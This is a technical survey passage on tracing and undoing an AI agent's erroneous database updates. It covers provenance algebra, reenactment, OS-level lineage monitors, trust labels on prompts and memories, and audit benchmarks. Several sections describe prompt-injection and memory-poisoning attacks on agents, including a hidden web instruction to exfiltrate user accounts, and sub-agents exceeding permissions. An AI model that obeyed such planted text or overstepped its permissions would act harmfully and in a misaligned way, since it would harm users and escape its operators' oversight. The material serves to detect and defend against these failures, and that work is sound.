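| Inserts a version | None involved | x +I p |
| Deletes a version | x − p | None involved |
| Modifies a version | x − p | y +M (x · p) |

Here y is the annotation the new version already had, or 0 if that version didn't exist. If a modification makes several versions identical, the sum of their annotations replaces x.

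To find which versions exist, the auditor evaluates the annotations as in the Boolean semiring and reads x − p as "x and not p". A 0 can also stand for a transaction that didn't run. So x − 0 = x, because a deletion that never ran removes nothing, and x · 0 = 0, because a modification that never ran produces nothing.

Let *a* be the annotation of account 17 before 10:00 and *p* the annotation of the agent's transaction. After the transaction, the 5% version has the annotation a − p, and the 15% version has 0 +M (a · p), which simplifies to a · p. If a and p are both 1 (true), only the 15% version exists. If p is 0 instead, the annotations become a and 0, so only the 5% version exists, as if the agent had never acted.

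The clerk's correction at 10:10, transaction *q*, makes the example more interesting. The system keeps the 5% version in the table along with its annotation, and the clerk's statement changes the phone number wherever the account number is 17. It therefore applies to both versions, which produces four:

| Version of account 17 | Annotation | Exists now? | Exists if p = 0? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
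| 5%, old phone number | (a − p) − q | No | No |
| 5%, new phone number | (a − p) · q | No | Yes |
| 15%, old phone number | (a · p) − q | No | No |
| 15%, new phone number | (a · p) · q | Yes | No |

Removing the agent's transaction leaves the account with the 5% discount and the corrected phone number, which is what the company wants. The account never had both values at once, so no backup contains this combination.

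### Equivalent transactions

As with queries, equivalent ways of reaching a result should have the same provenance. Bourhis and colleagues therefore add 12 axioms to the rules for 0. They derived them from a complete set of rules, published by Karabeg and Vianu in 1991, for deciding when two transactions of this kind are equivalent. Five of the axioms, slightly simplified, are:

| Axiom | What it means |
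| --- | --- |
| (x − p) − p = x − p | Deleting a version twice is the same as deleting it once. |
| (x +I p) − p = x − p | If a transaction inserts a version and then deletes it, only the deletion counts. |
| (x − p) +I p = x +I p | If a transaction deletes a version and then inserts it again, only the insertion counts. |
| (x +M (y · p)) − p = x − p | If a transaction modifies a record into this version and then removes the version, only the removal counts. |
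| x +M ((y − p) · p) = x | A transaction can't produce anything from a version it has already removed. |

With these axioms, two transactions produce equal annotations on every database exactly when they produce the same records on every database. This is the "equivalence invariance" in the paper's title.

Suppose the agent had first set the discount to 10% and then, in the same transaction, to 15%. The 10% version would end up with the annotation (a · p) − p, which the fourth axiom reduces to 0, so the provenance would be the same as if the agent had set the discount directly to 15%. That is convenient for a repair, but an investigator would need the audit log to find out about the earlier 10% setting.

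The axioms also limit what the annotations can measure. Bourhis and colleagues note that monus, the operation some researchers use for queries that exclude records, doesn't generally satisfy the third axiom. With monus on counts, subtracting 2 from 1 gives 0 and then adding 2 gives 2, whereas 1 + 2 is 3, so the annotations can't count duplicates this way. They can track trust, though, so a company could mark every transaction by a suspect agent as untrusted and see which records it would have without those transactions.

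### Which updates the algebra covers, and at what cost

The model covers only "hyperplane" updates, which compare fields with constants, using only "equal" or "not equal", and set fields to constants. An update can set a discount to 15, but it can't add 10 to the discount, select discounts below 10, or use a subquery. The agent's list of 40 account numbers would have to become 40 statements, all annotated p. The model doesn't cover the billing query, which joins accounts to orders, so the auditor would still need ordinary query provenance for the invoices. Bourhis and colleagues expect that covering more kinds of update would mean giving up equivalence invariance, because nobody has found a complete set of axioms for the additional kinds.

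Since all 40 changes share one variable, setting p to 0 also reverses the 34 correct discounts. An auditor could remove only the six wrong discounts if those six had their own variable, but assigning it would require knowing in advance how to group the changes.

If a system applies the rules without simplifying the annotations, they can grow exponentially with the number of statements in a transaction, for example when the statements repeatedly change one version into another and back. Bourhis and colleagues use the axioms to simplify each annotation after every update, which keeps the total size of the annotations proportional to the size of the database and the transaction.

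The experiments used a Python prototype and TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates order processing, with 2.1 million records and up to 1,966 updates. The longest run took 283 seconds without provenance, 330 with simplified annotations and 401 with unsimplified ones. On a synthetic table of a million records, the times were 77, 79 and 97 seconds, but even simplified annotations roughly doubled memory use. The prototype had no indexes and scanned the whole table for every update. This slow baseline probably makes the overhead look smaller than it would be in a production database.

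With the annotations, working out the effect of deleting a record from the original TPC-C data took 1.94 seconds, compared with 89 seconds for rerunning the updates. On the synthetic data it took 0.86 seconds, compared with 78. The researchers didn't time the removal of a transaction, but it uses the same calculation with a different variable set to 0, so the speedup should be similar.

In *Demonstration of ProvSQL Update Provenance Through Temporal Databases*, Widiaatmaja and Senellart added update provenance based on this model to ProvSQL. According to ProvSQL's developer guide, *Data-Modification Tracking*, each statement gets its own variable, rather than each transaction. An auditor could therefore cancel one statement of a transaction and keep the others. ProvSQL also stores each statement's text, user and time.

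ProvSQL can also evaluate an annotation as a period of time. If the company cancelled the agent's statement at 12:30, the statement's period would run from 10:00 to 12:30. The history would still show that the 15% discount was in force when the billing job ran.

Using this feature on a live accounts table would take some care because old versions of rows stay in the table. A billing job that ignored the annotations could read account 17 twice, once at each discount. The feature is off by default, and ProvSQL's user guide, *Data Modification Tracking*, still describes it as experimental.

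### Reenacting the agent's update

Reenactment adds no annotations while transactions run. Arab, Gawlick and colleagues (2016), in *Reenactment for Read-Committed Snapshot Isolation*, instead turn each past update into a query that computes the same result from the old data. The agent's update was:

```
UPDATE accounts SET discount = 15
WHERE account IN (3, 17, ...);
```

An update gives matching records a new value and leaves the others as they were. A query can express this with CASE, SQL's form of "if, then, else":

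```
SELECT account,
  CASE WHEN account IN (3, 17, ...)
       THEN 15 ELSE discount END AS discount,
  phone
FROM accounts AS OF '10:00';
```

The AS OF clause, whose syntax varies between databases, reads the table as it was just before the update. The query returns all 1,000 accounts as they stood after the update, without changing the live database. A deletion becomes a query that keeps the records that don't match the deletion's condition, and an insertion becomes a union of the table and the new record.

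The auditor then instruments the query, which means adding columns for the provenance:

```
SELECT account,
  CASE WHEN account IN (3, 17, ...)
       THEN 15 ELSE discount END AS discount,
  phone,
  discount AS old_discount,
  phone AS old_phone,
  TRUE AS changed_by_statement_1
FROM accounts AS OF '10:00'
WHERE account IN (3, 17, ...);
```

The last line limits the output to the 40 accounts that the agent changed. The row for account 17 contains the new discount of 15, the old discount of 5 and a mark showing that statement 1 made the change.

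For a transaction with several statements, each statement's query reads from the previous statement's query. The result has one true-or-false column per statement, so an auditor can see which statements affected a record. In the underlying model, an annotation records every step in order. If the agent had changed 5% to 10% and then to 15%, the annotation would show two updates, whereas the algebra of Bourhis and colleagues would show only the net effect.

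Nested queries can overwhelm a database. In *Optimizing Provenance Computations*, Niu and Glavic (2016) explain that some databases merge these queries into a single expression, which can grow exponentially. Suppose each of 20 statements adds 1 to certain discounts. Each statement becomes a CASE expression that mentions the previous discount twice, once for records that match and once for those that don't, so the merged expression would mention the original discount about a million times. Niu and Glavic avoid this by simplifying the queries first and controlling when the database merges them.

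### What a company must have kept

Reenactment needs the text of each statement, the time it ran and the old versions of the tables. The text must include the actual values. Applications often send a template such as "SET discount = ?" and supply a value such as 15 separately, and the statement can't be rerun from the template alone. If a statement called a random-number function or read the clock, reenactment also needs the value that was returned.

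Oracle, SQL Server and DB2 can keep a log of statements and old versions of rows. In PostgreSQL, a company would have to add triggers to save the old versions and get the statement text from another source, such as the harness's log.

Niu, Arab and colleagues (2017), in *Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment*, estimate that keeping these records slows a write-only workload by 20% and a mixed one by about 5%. They measured this on a commercial database that they couldn't name under its licence. Arab and colleagues report an overhead of at least about 133% for calculating provenance while the transactions run. Reenactment leaves most of the work until the audit, which suits a company that rarely investigates errors. Reenactment queries can take seconds on tables with millions of records, although one unfiltered test of a transaction with 1,000 updates hadn't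 finished after 1,000 seconds.

### Transactions that overlap

Reenactment also has to give each statement the data it originally saw, which may not have been the latest data at the time. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction sees what other transactions committed before it started, plus its own changes. If the billing job had started just before 10:00 under this setting and finished at 10:05, all its invoices would have used the old 5% discounts. An auditor who compared only the invoices' timestamps with the agent's commit time would wrongly suspect 40 of them.

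Niu and colleagues give an example of an error caused by two transactions overlapping. A customer has $50 in checking and $30 in savings. One transaction withdraws $70 from checking while the other withdraws $40 from savings. Each is supposed to record an overdraft if the combined balance falls below zero. The first calculates −$20 + $30 = $10 and the second calculates $50 − $10 = $40, so neither records an overdraft, although the customer ends up $30 overdrawn. Replaying the withdrawals one after the other would produce the missing overdraft record and hide the cause. Reenactment runs each transaction on the balances it originally read, which reproduces the error.

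Read committed, another common setting, is harder to reenact because each statement sees everything committed before that statement began, so two statements in one transaction can see different data. Arab and colleagues found that reading the table once is usually enough, rather than once per statement. A record that a transaction has changed stays locked until the transaction commits, so the version the transaction started from is still in the committed data at that point. The query can read the table as it stood just before the commit and hide from each statement any versions that didn't exist when that statement ran.

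### Rewriting the morning's history

An auditor can also reenact a hypothetical history. *Efficient Answering of Historical What-if Queries* (Campbell, Arab and Glavic, 2022) describes a system that lets a user replace, remove or add a past statement. The system reenacts the original and modified histories and returns the records that differ. For the accounts table, the auditor could replace the agent's list of 40 account numbers with the 34 correct ones. The system would return six pairs of records, with 15% in one version and 5% in the other. Both versions of account 17 would have the corrected phone number.

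The system saves time by leaving out of the reenactment any data and statements that couldn't affect the answer. Here it could ignore the 960 accounts in neither list and the 300 legitimate changes to them.

The algebra can still give the right answer when a later statement reads the agent's value. Suppose a job at 11:30 had given "gold" status to every account with a discount of exactly 15%. In the modified history, account 17 has a discount of 5%, so it keeps its ordinary status. The algebra gives the same result, because the gold version's annotation includes p and that version disappears when p is 0. Conversely, if the job had sent vouchers to accounts at 5%, its condition would also have matched the old version of account 17 that the system kept, so setting p to 0 would reveal the missing voucher.

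This works because the condition is part of the recorded statement. If an application reads the discount, decides in its own code and then sends "give account 17 gold status", the log contains only the last step, and replaying it gives account 17 gold status even when the discount is 5%.

*Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in a bank transfer. The application reads the sender's balance, subtracts the amount in its own code and writes the result back. If the bank removes an earlier fraudulent transfer and replays the log, the database writes the old result again, although it was computed from a balance that is no longer correct.

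The clerk's correction could fail in the same way. Many applications save every field on a form, including those the user didn't change. If the clerk's application did this, the clerk's statement would have set the phone number and also set the discount to 15. With the agent's transaction removed, account 17 would still end up at 15%, and the provenance would attribute that discount to the clerk.

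If the billing job calculates invoices with a single SQL statement, reenactment can correct the total from $850 to $950. But if the job's own code calculates the total and inserts 850, replaying the insertion produces the wrong invoice again.

Ko and colleagues address this by having developers write the application's logic as procedures inside the database, so that a replay runs the logic again. Their system tracks which columns and rows each statement uses and replays only the statements that depend on the change. In their tests, it was 10.5 to 693.3 times as fast as rolling back and replaying everything in MariaDB. Most companies would have to rewrite their applications to use the system. The framework prevents a web page from automatically feeding displayed results back into the database, because the system can't track data once it is on the screen.

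A person can still read a value on the screen and act on it. Suppose the customer behind account 17 phoned at 11:45 to ask for a better price, and an employee refused because the account already showed a 15% discount. The employee might have agreed if it had shown 5%, but the database stores the refusal as an ordinary entry, so every replay repeats it. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a user who removes the statement that created a customer. That customer could never have placed any orders, but the order statements stay in the history unless the user removes them too. They leave learning such connections to future work.

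*HypeR* (2022) instead answers hypothetical questions using a probabilistic model of how some values in a database influence others. Such a model might estimate how often employees refuse a request at each discount level, but it couldn't establish what a particular employee would have said to a particular customer.

Another agent that read the 15% before acting would pose the same difficulty as the employee. Its statements are in the log, but its decision came from a prompt that contained the wrong discount. Running the model again with 5% in the prompt might not give the decision it would have made that morning. An auditor can therefore rely on the hypothetical accounts table only after checking the later statements from people, programs and agents that could have seen one of the six wrong discounts.

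## Causal lineage through programs, files and the model's context

A program may export a wrong discount from the database to a file, and another agent may read the file and act on it in a way that affects the database. To follow such a path, an auditor needs causal lineage, the chain of recorded dependencies that links a change to what influenced it and to what it influenced. A recorded dependency usually shows only that one step had access to the output of another, so causal lineage doesn't prove causation, despite its name.

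### Order, dependency and cause

Suppose the agent didn't pick the 40 accounts itself. It ran a script that took the account numbers from an old customer file, and the file still listed six customers who no longer qualified for the higher discount. Three events from the ten minutes before the update have different relationships to the error:

| Event | Does the harness's log link it to the update? | Would the six discounts have stayed at 5% without it? |
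| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:50: An employee edits account 900 | No | No |
| 9:55: The agent reads last year's discount report | Yes, the report was in the prompt | No, the agent would have made the same update |
| 9:58: The script reads the old customer file | No, the log shows only that a script ran | Yes |

The last column is a counterfactual test. An event counts as a cause if the outcome would have been different without it, with everything else unchanged. Time order rules out only events after 10:00. The recorded dependency misleads the auditor here by pointing to the discount report instead of the customer file.

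The auditor must also decide what replaces the removed event. With no customer file, the script would have failed and all 40 discounts would have stayed at 5%. The script would have raised only the correct 34 if the file had been up to date. The second comparison is more useful because it isolates the effect of the outdated entries.

The test is misleading when either of two events would have been enough. If the sales manager's request had also listed the six customers, removing only the request or only the file would have changed nothing, so neither would count as a cause. The auditor would have to remove both to see an effect. For queries, provenance polynomials represent such alternatives as a sum, as in a·o1 + a·o2.

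Reenactment can carry out the test exactly for a database transaction. To test a model's decision, the company would have to remove an item from the prompt and rerun the model several times, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. If the agent included the six accounts in nine of ten runs with a document and in one of ten without it, the document probably mattered. The company would need the complete original prompt, access to the same version of the model and a new set of runs for every item.

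Evidence can also influence a decision without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for agents, gives the example of a false memory that causes an action but doesn't justify it. Similarly, the old customer file caused the six wrong discounts, but the company's discount policy doesn't support them. The auditor still needs to identify the file to prevent the same error from happening again.

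### Following processes and files

The harness's log missed the customer file because the script opened it. The operating system carries out every file read, whichever program requests it, so a monitor at that level can record this one. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built such a monitor with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the operating system when chosen events occur. The monitor marks the agent's process (a process is a running program) and spreads the mark by four rules:

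- When a marked process starts another process, the child inherits the mark.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark.
- When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
- When a marked child process exits, its parent receives the mark.

The monitor counts only successful operations and logs each step so that an auditor can rebuild the path. Suppose a monitored agent had written the old customer file the night before. The second rule would mark the file, and the third would connect it to the script that read it at 9:58, even if the two programs had nothing else in common. Renaming the file in between wouldn't break the connection, because the mark is attached to the file rather than its name.

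The fourth rule keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the agent that started them. It can also create false links, since a parent may ignore everything its child produced. Cui and colleagues accept this deliberately and call the result a conservative association, not proof that data moved.

Agent-Warden was tested on a chain of events that crosses from an agent to an unrelated program. An agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and then had it renamed. A separate monitoring script, which the agent hadn't started, ran a command that read the renamed file and later wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that traces what an application reports about itself, recorded the agent's part of the chain but nothing that connected it to the second script. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs with each of two ways of storing the marks, on each of two types of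 processor.

Cui and colleagues wrote the test scenario to produce the chain they expected, so the 120 successes mainly show that the software follows its rules reliably. Langfuse could have connected the two programs if both had passed along a shared identifier, but a company can't count on every script an agent might write to do that.

To measure the monitor's overhead, the researchers ran 1,000 cycles of starting processes, running commands, and reading, writing and renaming files. The cycles took 0.2% to 3.5% longer with the monitor, and the operating system used 0.6% to 3.7% more processor time. The smallest slowdown, 0.2% ± 1.2, is within the measurement noise. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so the slowdown would probably be smaller for them.

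Agent-Warden follows ordinary files but not network connections, pipes between programs or files that programs map directly into memory. This matters for the accounts table because an agent normally reaches a database through a network connection. Agent-Warden could link the customer file to the script, but the auditor would still need the label in the write-ahead log to link the script's run to the 40 discounts. The marks on files also disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory.

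### Matching model responses to actions

Agent-Warden records nothing about prompts, so it can't show which response from the model led the agent to start the script. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, address that gap. Their system, which also uses eBPF, captures the agent's traffic with the model at the point where the encryption library handles it as plain text. It separately records processes, file activity and network connections, and then looks for three signs that an action belongs to a response:

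- The process that acted descends from the agent's process.
- The action came within a short window, set between 100 and 500 milliseconds, after the response.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the action.

If the model's response contained the command to run the discount script and a child of the agent's process ran that script 50 milliseconds later, the matching command, the parent process and the timing would all link the run to the response. A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

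With the coding agent Claude Code, monitoring added 3.4% to the time for exploring a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the monitor and three times without. In one of the three cases they describe, a project's README file directed an agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model judged the sequence a likely attack. The other two cases involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six coding agents that delayed each other by locking files.

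These cases show what the system can find but don't provide an error rate. The paper's claim that the three signs together definitively establish causation is too strong. Two responses may arrive within half a second of each other, and a script may wait a minute before it acts. Under the counterfactual test, a match between a response and an action is good evidence of a cause but not proof, because the model might have run the script whatever the latest message contained.

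An auditor could use the two systems together, with AgentSight connecting the script to a model response and Agent-Warden connecting the script's files to programs that read them later. Cui and colleagues note that the AgentSight paper does not specify a rule for following a file to an independent reader.

### Dependency explosion

Suppose a billing service runs all day. For each of 200 accounts in turn, it reads one order file and writes one invoice file. Each invoice depends on one order file, so there are 200 real dependencies. But a monitor that records only reads and writes can't determine which input the program used for which output. It has to link each invoice to every order file read so far, which produces 1 + 2 + … + 200, or 20,100 links.

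An error in the 17th order file would then make all 184 invoices from the 17th to the 200th suspect, although only one is wrong. If another long-running program reads any of the 184, all of its later output becomes suspect too. Researchers call this dependency explosion. Agent-Warden's rules have the same weakness, because a marked process keeps its mark and passes it to everything it writes afterwards.

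Developers can limit the explosion in an ordinary program by dividing its work into units. If the billing service starts a new process for each invoice, or logs where the work on each invoice begins and ends, the monitor can discard the false links.

The same problem is harder to fix in language models. A model produces every response from its whole prompt, so anything in the prompt may have influenced any action. If an agent reads 40 documents and then makes ten changes, there are 400 possible links from documents to changes. The model's code has no loop that handles one document at a time, and a sentence in one document can change how the model treats the other 39.

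Summaries spread the problem further. When a prompt grows too long, many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if the summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. Every later action is then recorded as depending on an untrusted source, whether or not it actually does.

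An auditor who treats all these links as real will have too much to check, but ignoring them may mean missing the cause. The methods below try to keep fewer links without losing the important ones.

### Labels on the parts of a prompt

In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness labels each segment of the prompt with an identifier, a hash, a source, a trust level and a sensitivity level. Whenever the harness moves content between the prompt, the session history, the agent's memory and the outside world, it records which segments went in and which came out, so an auditor can trace content through several steps.

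If the agent had read the customer file directly into its prompt, the record for tool call 7 might list these inputs:

| Segment | Source | Trust level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | The sales manager's request | Trusted |
| s2 | The company's discount policy | Trusted |
| s3 | The old customer file | Unchecked |

The auditor would know to look at s3 first. The labels don't show whether the model used it, only that it was there.

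The harness has to assign the labels itself, because text can contain false claims about its own source. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment by Kekatos and colleagues in which one planted line made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call the harness had actually issued prevented these misses.

Labels also have to survive every rewrite. The same paper cites tests by Zhan and colleagues in which agents merged older memories into new ones. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged memory kept a claim but lost the limits on how far the agent could rely on its source. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that had followed.

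To stop one untrusted segment from tainting everything, a harness can summarise trusted and untrusted material separately. It can also replace old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them, or store untrusted results in variables whose contents the model doesn't read. Like starting a new process for each invoice, these measures reduce false links by keeping unrelated material apart.

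### Lineage for memories

An agent's memory can carry an error into later runs, long after the original prompt is gone. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records the parents of every memory, the earlier entries that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly the parent influenced the new entry.

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1, which misses nothing in the prompt but brings back the dependency explosion. In the second, another language model scores each parent. The third measures how strongly the model attended to each parent while writing, which requires access to the model's internals.

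Trust levels run from 0 for trusted sources to 3 for external ones such as web pages. If *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight of the link from parent *p* to new entry *c*, and τ is a threshold that the company chooses, the rule is:

trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ.

A higher number means less trust, so the new entry inherits the level of its least trusted important parent. An entry with no parent above the threshold is trusted by default. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the system checks the memories that led to it and refuses the action if they descend from an untrusted source.

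Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of rewrites as long as every link's weight is above the threshold. In one of their simulations, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each further link is 30% weaker, so the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives three summaries but not five. Lowering the threshold can keep the label, but then more parents with little influence count as important.

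The main test used scripted attacks, with one fixed outcome for each combination of attack and defence. All three attacks succeeded without a defence, and MemLineage stopped all of them. Digital signatures on memories stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer planted an entry. They couldn't stop a harmful instruction that the agent itself had summarised and signed.

The MemLineage evaluation also included a two-session task with live models, in which an agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. Without a defence, one model carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials and another in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, and a third model never attempted the action under any defence. With samples this small, the true failure rate could still be well above zero.

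Another comparison in the same paper shows how dependency explosion can block legitimate actions. It covers 13 such actions, including bank transfers and emails, for which the prompt contained both trusted and untrusted material. A rule that treated the whole prompt as untrusted blocked all 13. A rule that traced each argument separately allowed 9, some of them after replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted source, and blocked every value that an attacker had supplied. For tool call 7, the second kind of rule could accept the 15% because it came from the manager's request, but still stop the update because the account numbers came from an unchecked file.

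The method depends on recording each memory's parents. If the agent writes a memory without a link to the web page behind it, the default rule treats the memory as trusted. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories without parents, but it also blocked a harmless case where a user had stored a direct instruction. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.08, not counting the extra model call if a second model sets the weights.

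### Columns behind a stored result

When an agent gets its information from a database query, the query lists the data it uses, so the auditor can record a few columns instead of everything in the prompt. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) applies this to agents from different departments that share stored results. Each result has a list of the tables, columns and filters used to produce it.

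Their example is a list of high-value customers that a finance agent computes from customers' incomes. The list contains no incomes, so an ordinary system would pass it to a marketing agent that isn't allowed to see income data. With column-level lineage, the system returns a stored result only if the requester may see every sensitive column used to compute it. Otherwise the requester has to compute a new result from permitted data.

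In simulations with two sets of tables, sharing without lineage leaked restricted information at rates of 18.8% and 25.5%. With complete lineage the rate was zero, but this follows from the rule and isn't an experimental finding. Complete lineage also reduced the reuse of stored results from 95.8% to about 82%. Sangaraju and Vissa stress that the leak rates depend on the mix of requests they simulated.

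The more informative experiment removed part of the lineage. When the system recorded only half of the columns, leaks continued at 16.3% and 10.3%. They stopped once it recorded 75% for the simpler set of tables and 90% for the more complex one. Partial lineage can therefore give an auditor false reassurance, especially when queries combine many tables.

The researchers avoided relying on the agent's own account by placing a program between the agent and the database to read each query and extract its columns. A trial with a real agent produced no leaks in nine exchanges, but that is too few to judge reliability with much confidence. The program can miss columns hidden behind a database view (a stored query that behaves like a table) or inside a stored procedure. It also can't connect a "risk score" to the incomes it was calculated from if nobody recorded where the score came from.

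In the accounts example, column-level lineage would help identify the affected set. If an agent had computed and stored the average discount at 11:30, the lineage of that average would include the discount column, and the auditor would know to recompute it. But the lineage of a stored total for one account outside the 40 would include the same column, so the auditor would need record-level provenance to rule out that total. The lineage of a query also doesn't explain why the agent chose to run it.

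### Recording the links or rebuilding them

The methods so far cover different parts of an agent's work, so an auditor needs a common format to combine them. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard describes provenance using entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (people, organisations or software responsible for an activity). *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard with types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses.

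In this format, the model call behind tool call 7 used a prompt and generated a response. The tool execution "was informed by" the model call, used the list of accounts and generated the changed discounts. Because prompts and ordinary data are in the same graph, an auditor can trace a wrong discount back to the prompt, or a bad prompt forward to everything that followed from it.

Souza and colleagues demonstrate the model on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics program scores the options for each printed layer, and an agent uses a language model to choose one. Each choice goes into the prompt for the next layer, and a typical workflow may run for thousands of rounds. The long chain of dependencies is real in this case, because an early mistake can affect every later layer.

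The evaluation is a demonstration and doesn't measure accuracy or overhead. The live connection from the printer's sensors was still under development. The software captures only functions and model calls that a developer has connected to it. It links a whole prompt to a whole response, so it doesn't solve dependency explosion within the prompt.

Often nobody has recorded the links. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, rebuild them afterwards from ordinary logs. Their graph also separates tool calls from the data they use and produce, but it keeps three kinds of evidence apart:

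| Kind of link | When AgentTrails adds it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | A later call contains an identifier from an earlier result | The script's arguments include the customer file's name |
| Candidate | The two share values, terms or column names | An account number appears in an earlier search result |
| Model-refined | A language model proposes a change to the draft graph | The model connects "our key customers" to the customer file |

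The system accepts a link proposed by a model only if the link is consistent with the order of events and the structure of the graph. Keeping the kinds of link separate is useful because the number 17 might be an account number in one place and a quantity in another. Even an exact link shows only that the same identifier appeared twice.

In one demonstration, an agent calculated a property of a modified hydrogen atom. The log lists the tool calls in order, while the graph shows that several independent quantities went into one constant, which the agent then used in two further calculations. Wu and colleagues have hand-labelled 234 true links in ten logs to test the method, but have so far reported only that the first results are promising.

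### Asking about one part of an action

An auditor rarely needs every influence on an action. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore make the auditor's question part of the search. Their benchmark, A3Bench, has 1,396 questions of four types. For tool call 7, they might be:

| Type of question | Example |
| --- | --- |
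| Policy basis | Which rule led the agent to raise discounts? |
| Parameter provenance | Where did account number 17 come from? |
| Failure propagation | Which earlier mistake led to the six wrong discounts? |
| Unsafe behaviour | Which instruction led the agent to exceed its authority? |

The correct answers may be four different steps in the same log. The questions come from simulated tasks such as customer service. A language model drafted the answers, and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the sources that both examined.

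Liu and colleagues' method uses small open models as stand-ins for the model that acted. It compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the part being traced, such as an update that doesn't commit to account 17. It then measures how sensitive the stand-in's preference between the two is to each earlier step, and gives extra weight to steps whose wording resembles the question. If three stand-ins produce different most likely sources, another model chooses among their top candidates.

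On 1,041 questions, this found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models tested. Both recovered the exact steps between the source and the action in only about 30% of cases. The comparison did not include the strongest models available by late 2026, which would probably do better.

When Liu and colleagues changed the question but kept the log and the action the same, the correct source ranked much lower. They scored each ranking by the position of the correct source, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The average was 0.671 with the right question, 0.510 with a general one and 0.355 with a question about another aspect of the action. A method that names one "main cause" for each action will therefore often give a cause that doesn't answer the auditor's question.

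The benchmark also included a method close to the counterfactual test, which removes one earlier step at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes. It needed about 41 runs of a stand-in model for each question and ranked the labelled source first in 32% to 45% of cases. Repetition may explain some of the misses. If account number 17 appears in three messages, for example, removing one changes little.

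Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history, not the causes inside the acting model. More than a third of the sources it identifies are wrong, so an auditor should use its results to decide what to read or test first, not as findings.

### How much recorded lineage helps

There is little evidence on whether recorded lineage improves an investigation. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests a complete provenance chain. In the most direct comparison, Shah and Kathrotia tested their transfer records on 240 controlled runs in November 2026.

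Half of the runs were normal. They included approved actions, summaries, merged memories, work passed to sub-agents and successful rollbacks. The other 120 contained planted faults, in six groups of 20:

- An outside text contained hidden instructions and a false claim about its source.
- A summary dropped one of the user's restrictions.
- A merged memory lost the limits on its source's authority.
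- An agent reused an approval after a rollback.
- A rollback left old state on the model's server.
- A sub-agent exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data.

For each kind of log, the researchers measured how many faults it revealed, how many normal runs it wrongly flagged, and how often following its records backwards from the failure led to the exact step where the fault began. One baseline used OpenTelemetry, a common tracing standard.

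| Records available | Faults detected | Normal runs flagged | Exact step found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry trace flagged many normal runs because it had no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked like violations. The checks that didn't use a model missed only summaries where paraphrasing had removed a restriction. For example, a summary might change "never discount account 17" to "be careful with account 17", and a program that looks for the account number would find nothing missing.

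Shah and Kathrotia then removed parts of the full records to see which ones mattered for finding the exact step. Without segment lineage, the figure fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the records of approvals and of the model server's state, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a summary. Segment lineage contributed most because many faults entered at one step and caused harm at another.

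The records took little time to write and little space to store. Across 20,000 trials, most types took between 12 and 22 millionths of a second to write, and summaries took about 82. A record averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 of them fill about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the original documents, any screenshots, and the extra model calls for checking paraphrases, whose overhead the researchers didn't measure.

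The difference between 16.7% and 98.3% probably overstates what a company would gain. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and each group of faults corresponds to information they built the records to hold. The tool-call log found 20 of the 120 faults, the size of one group, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on which groups a log could cover. The researchers acknowledge that their approach still needs broader testing with live models.

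On Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs without such lineage, Liu and colleagues found the exact faulty step in 23.8% of one set of cases and 15.5% of another. These figures are much lower than the 98.3%, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In a fairer test of transfer records, one team would plant the faults and another would decide what to record without knowing what the faults were.

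## Rollback, selective undo and compensation

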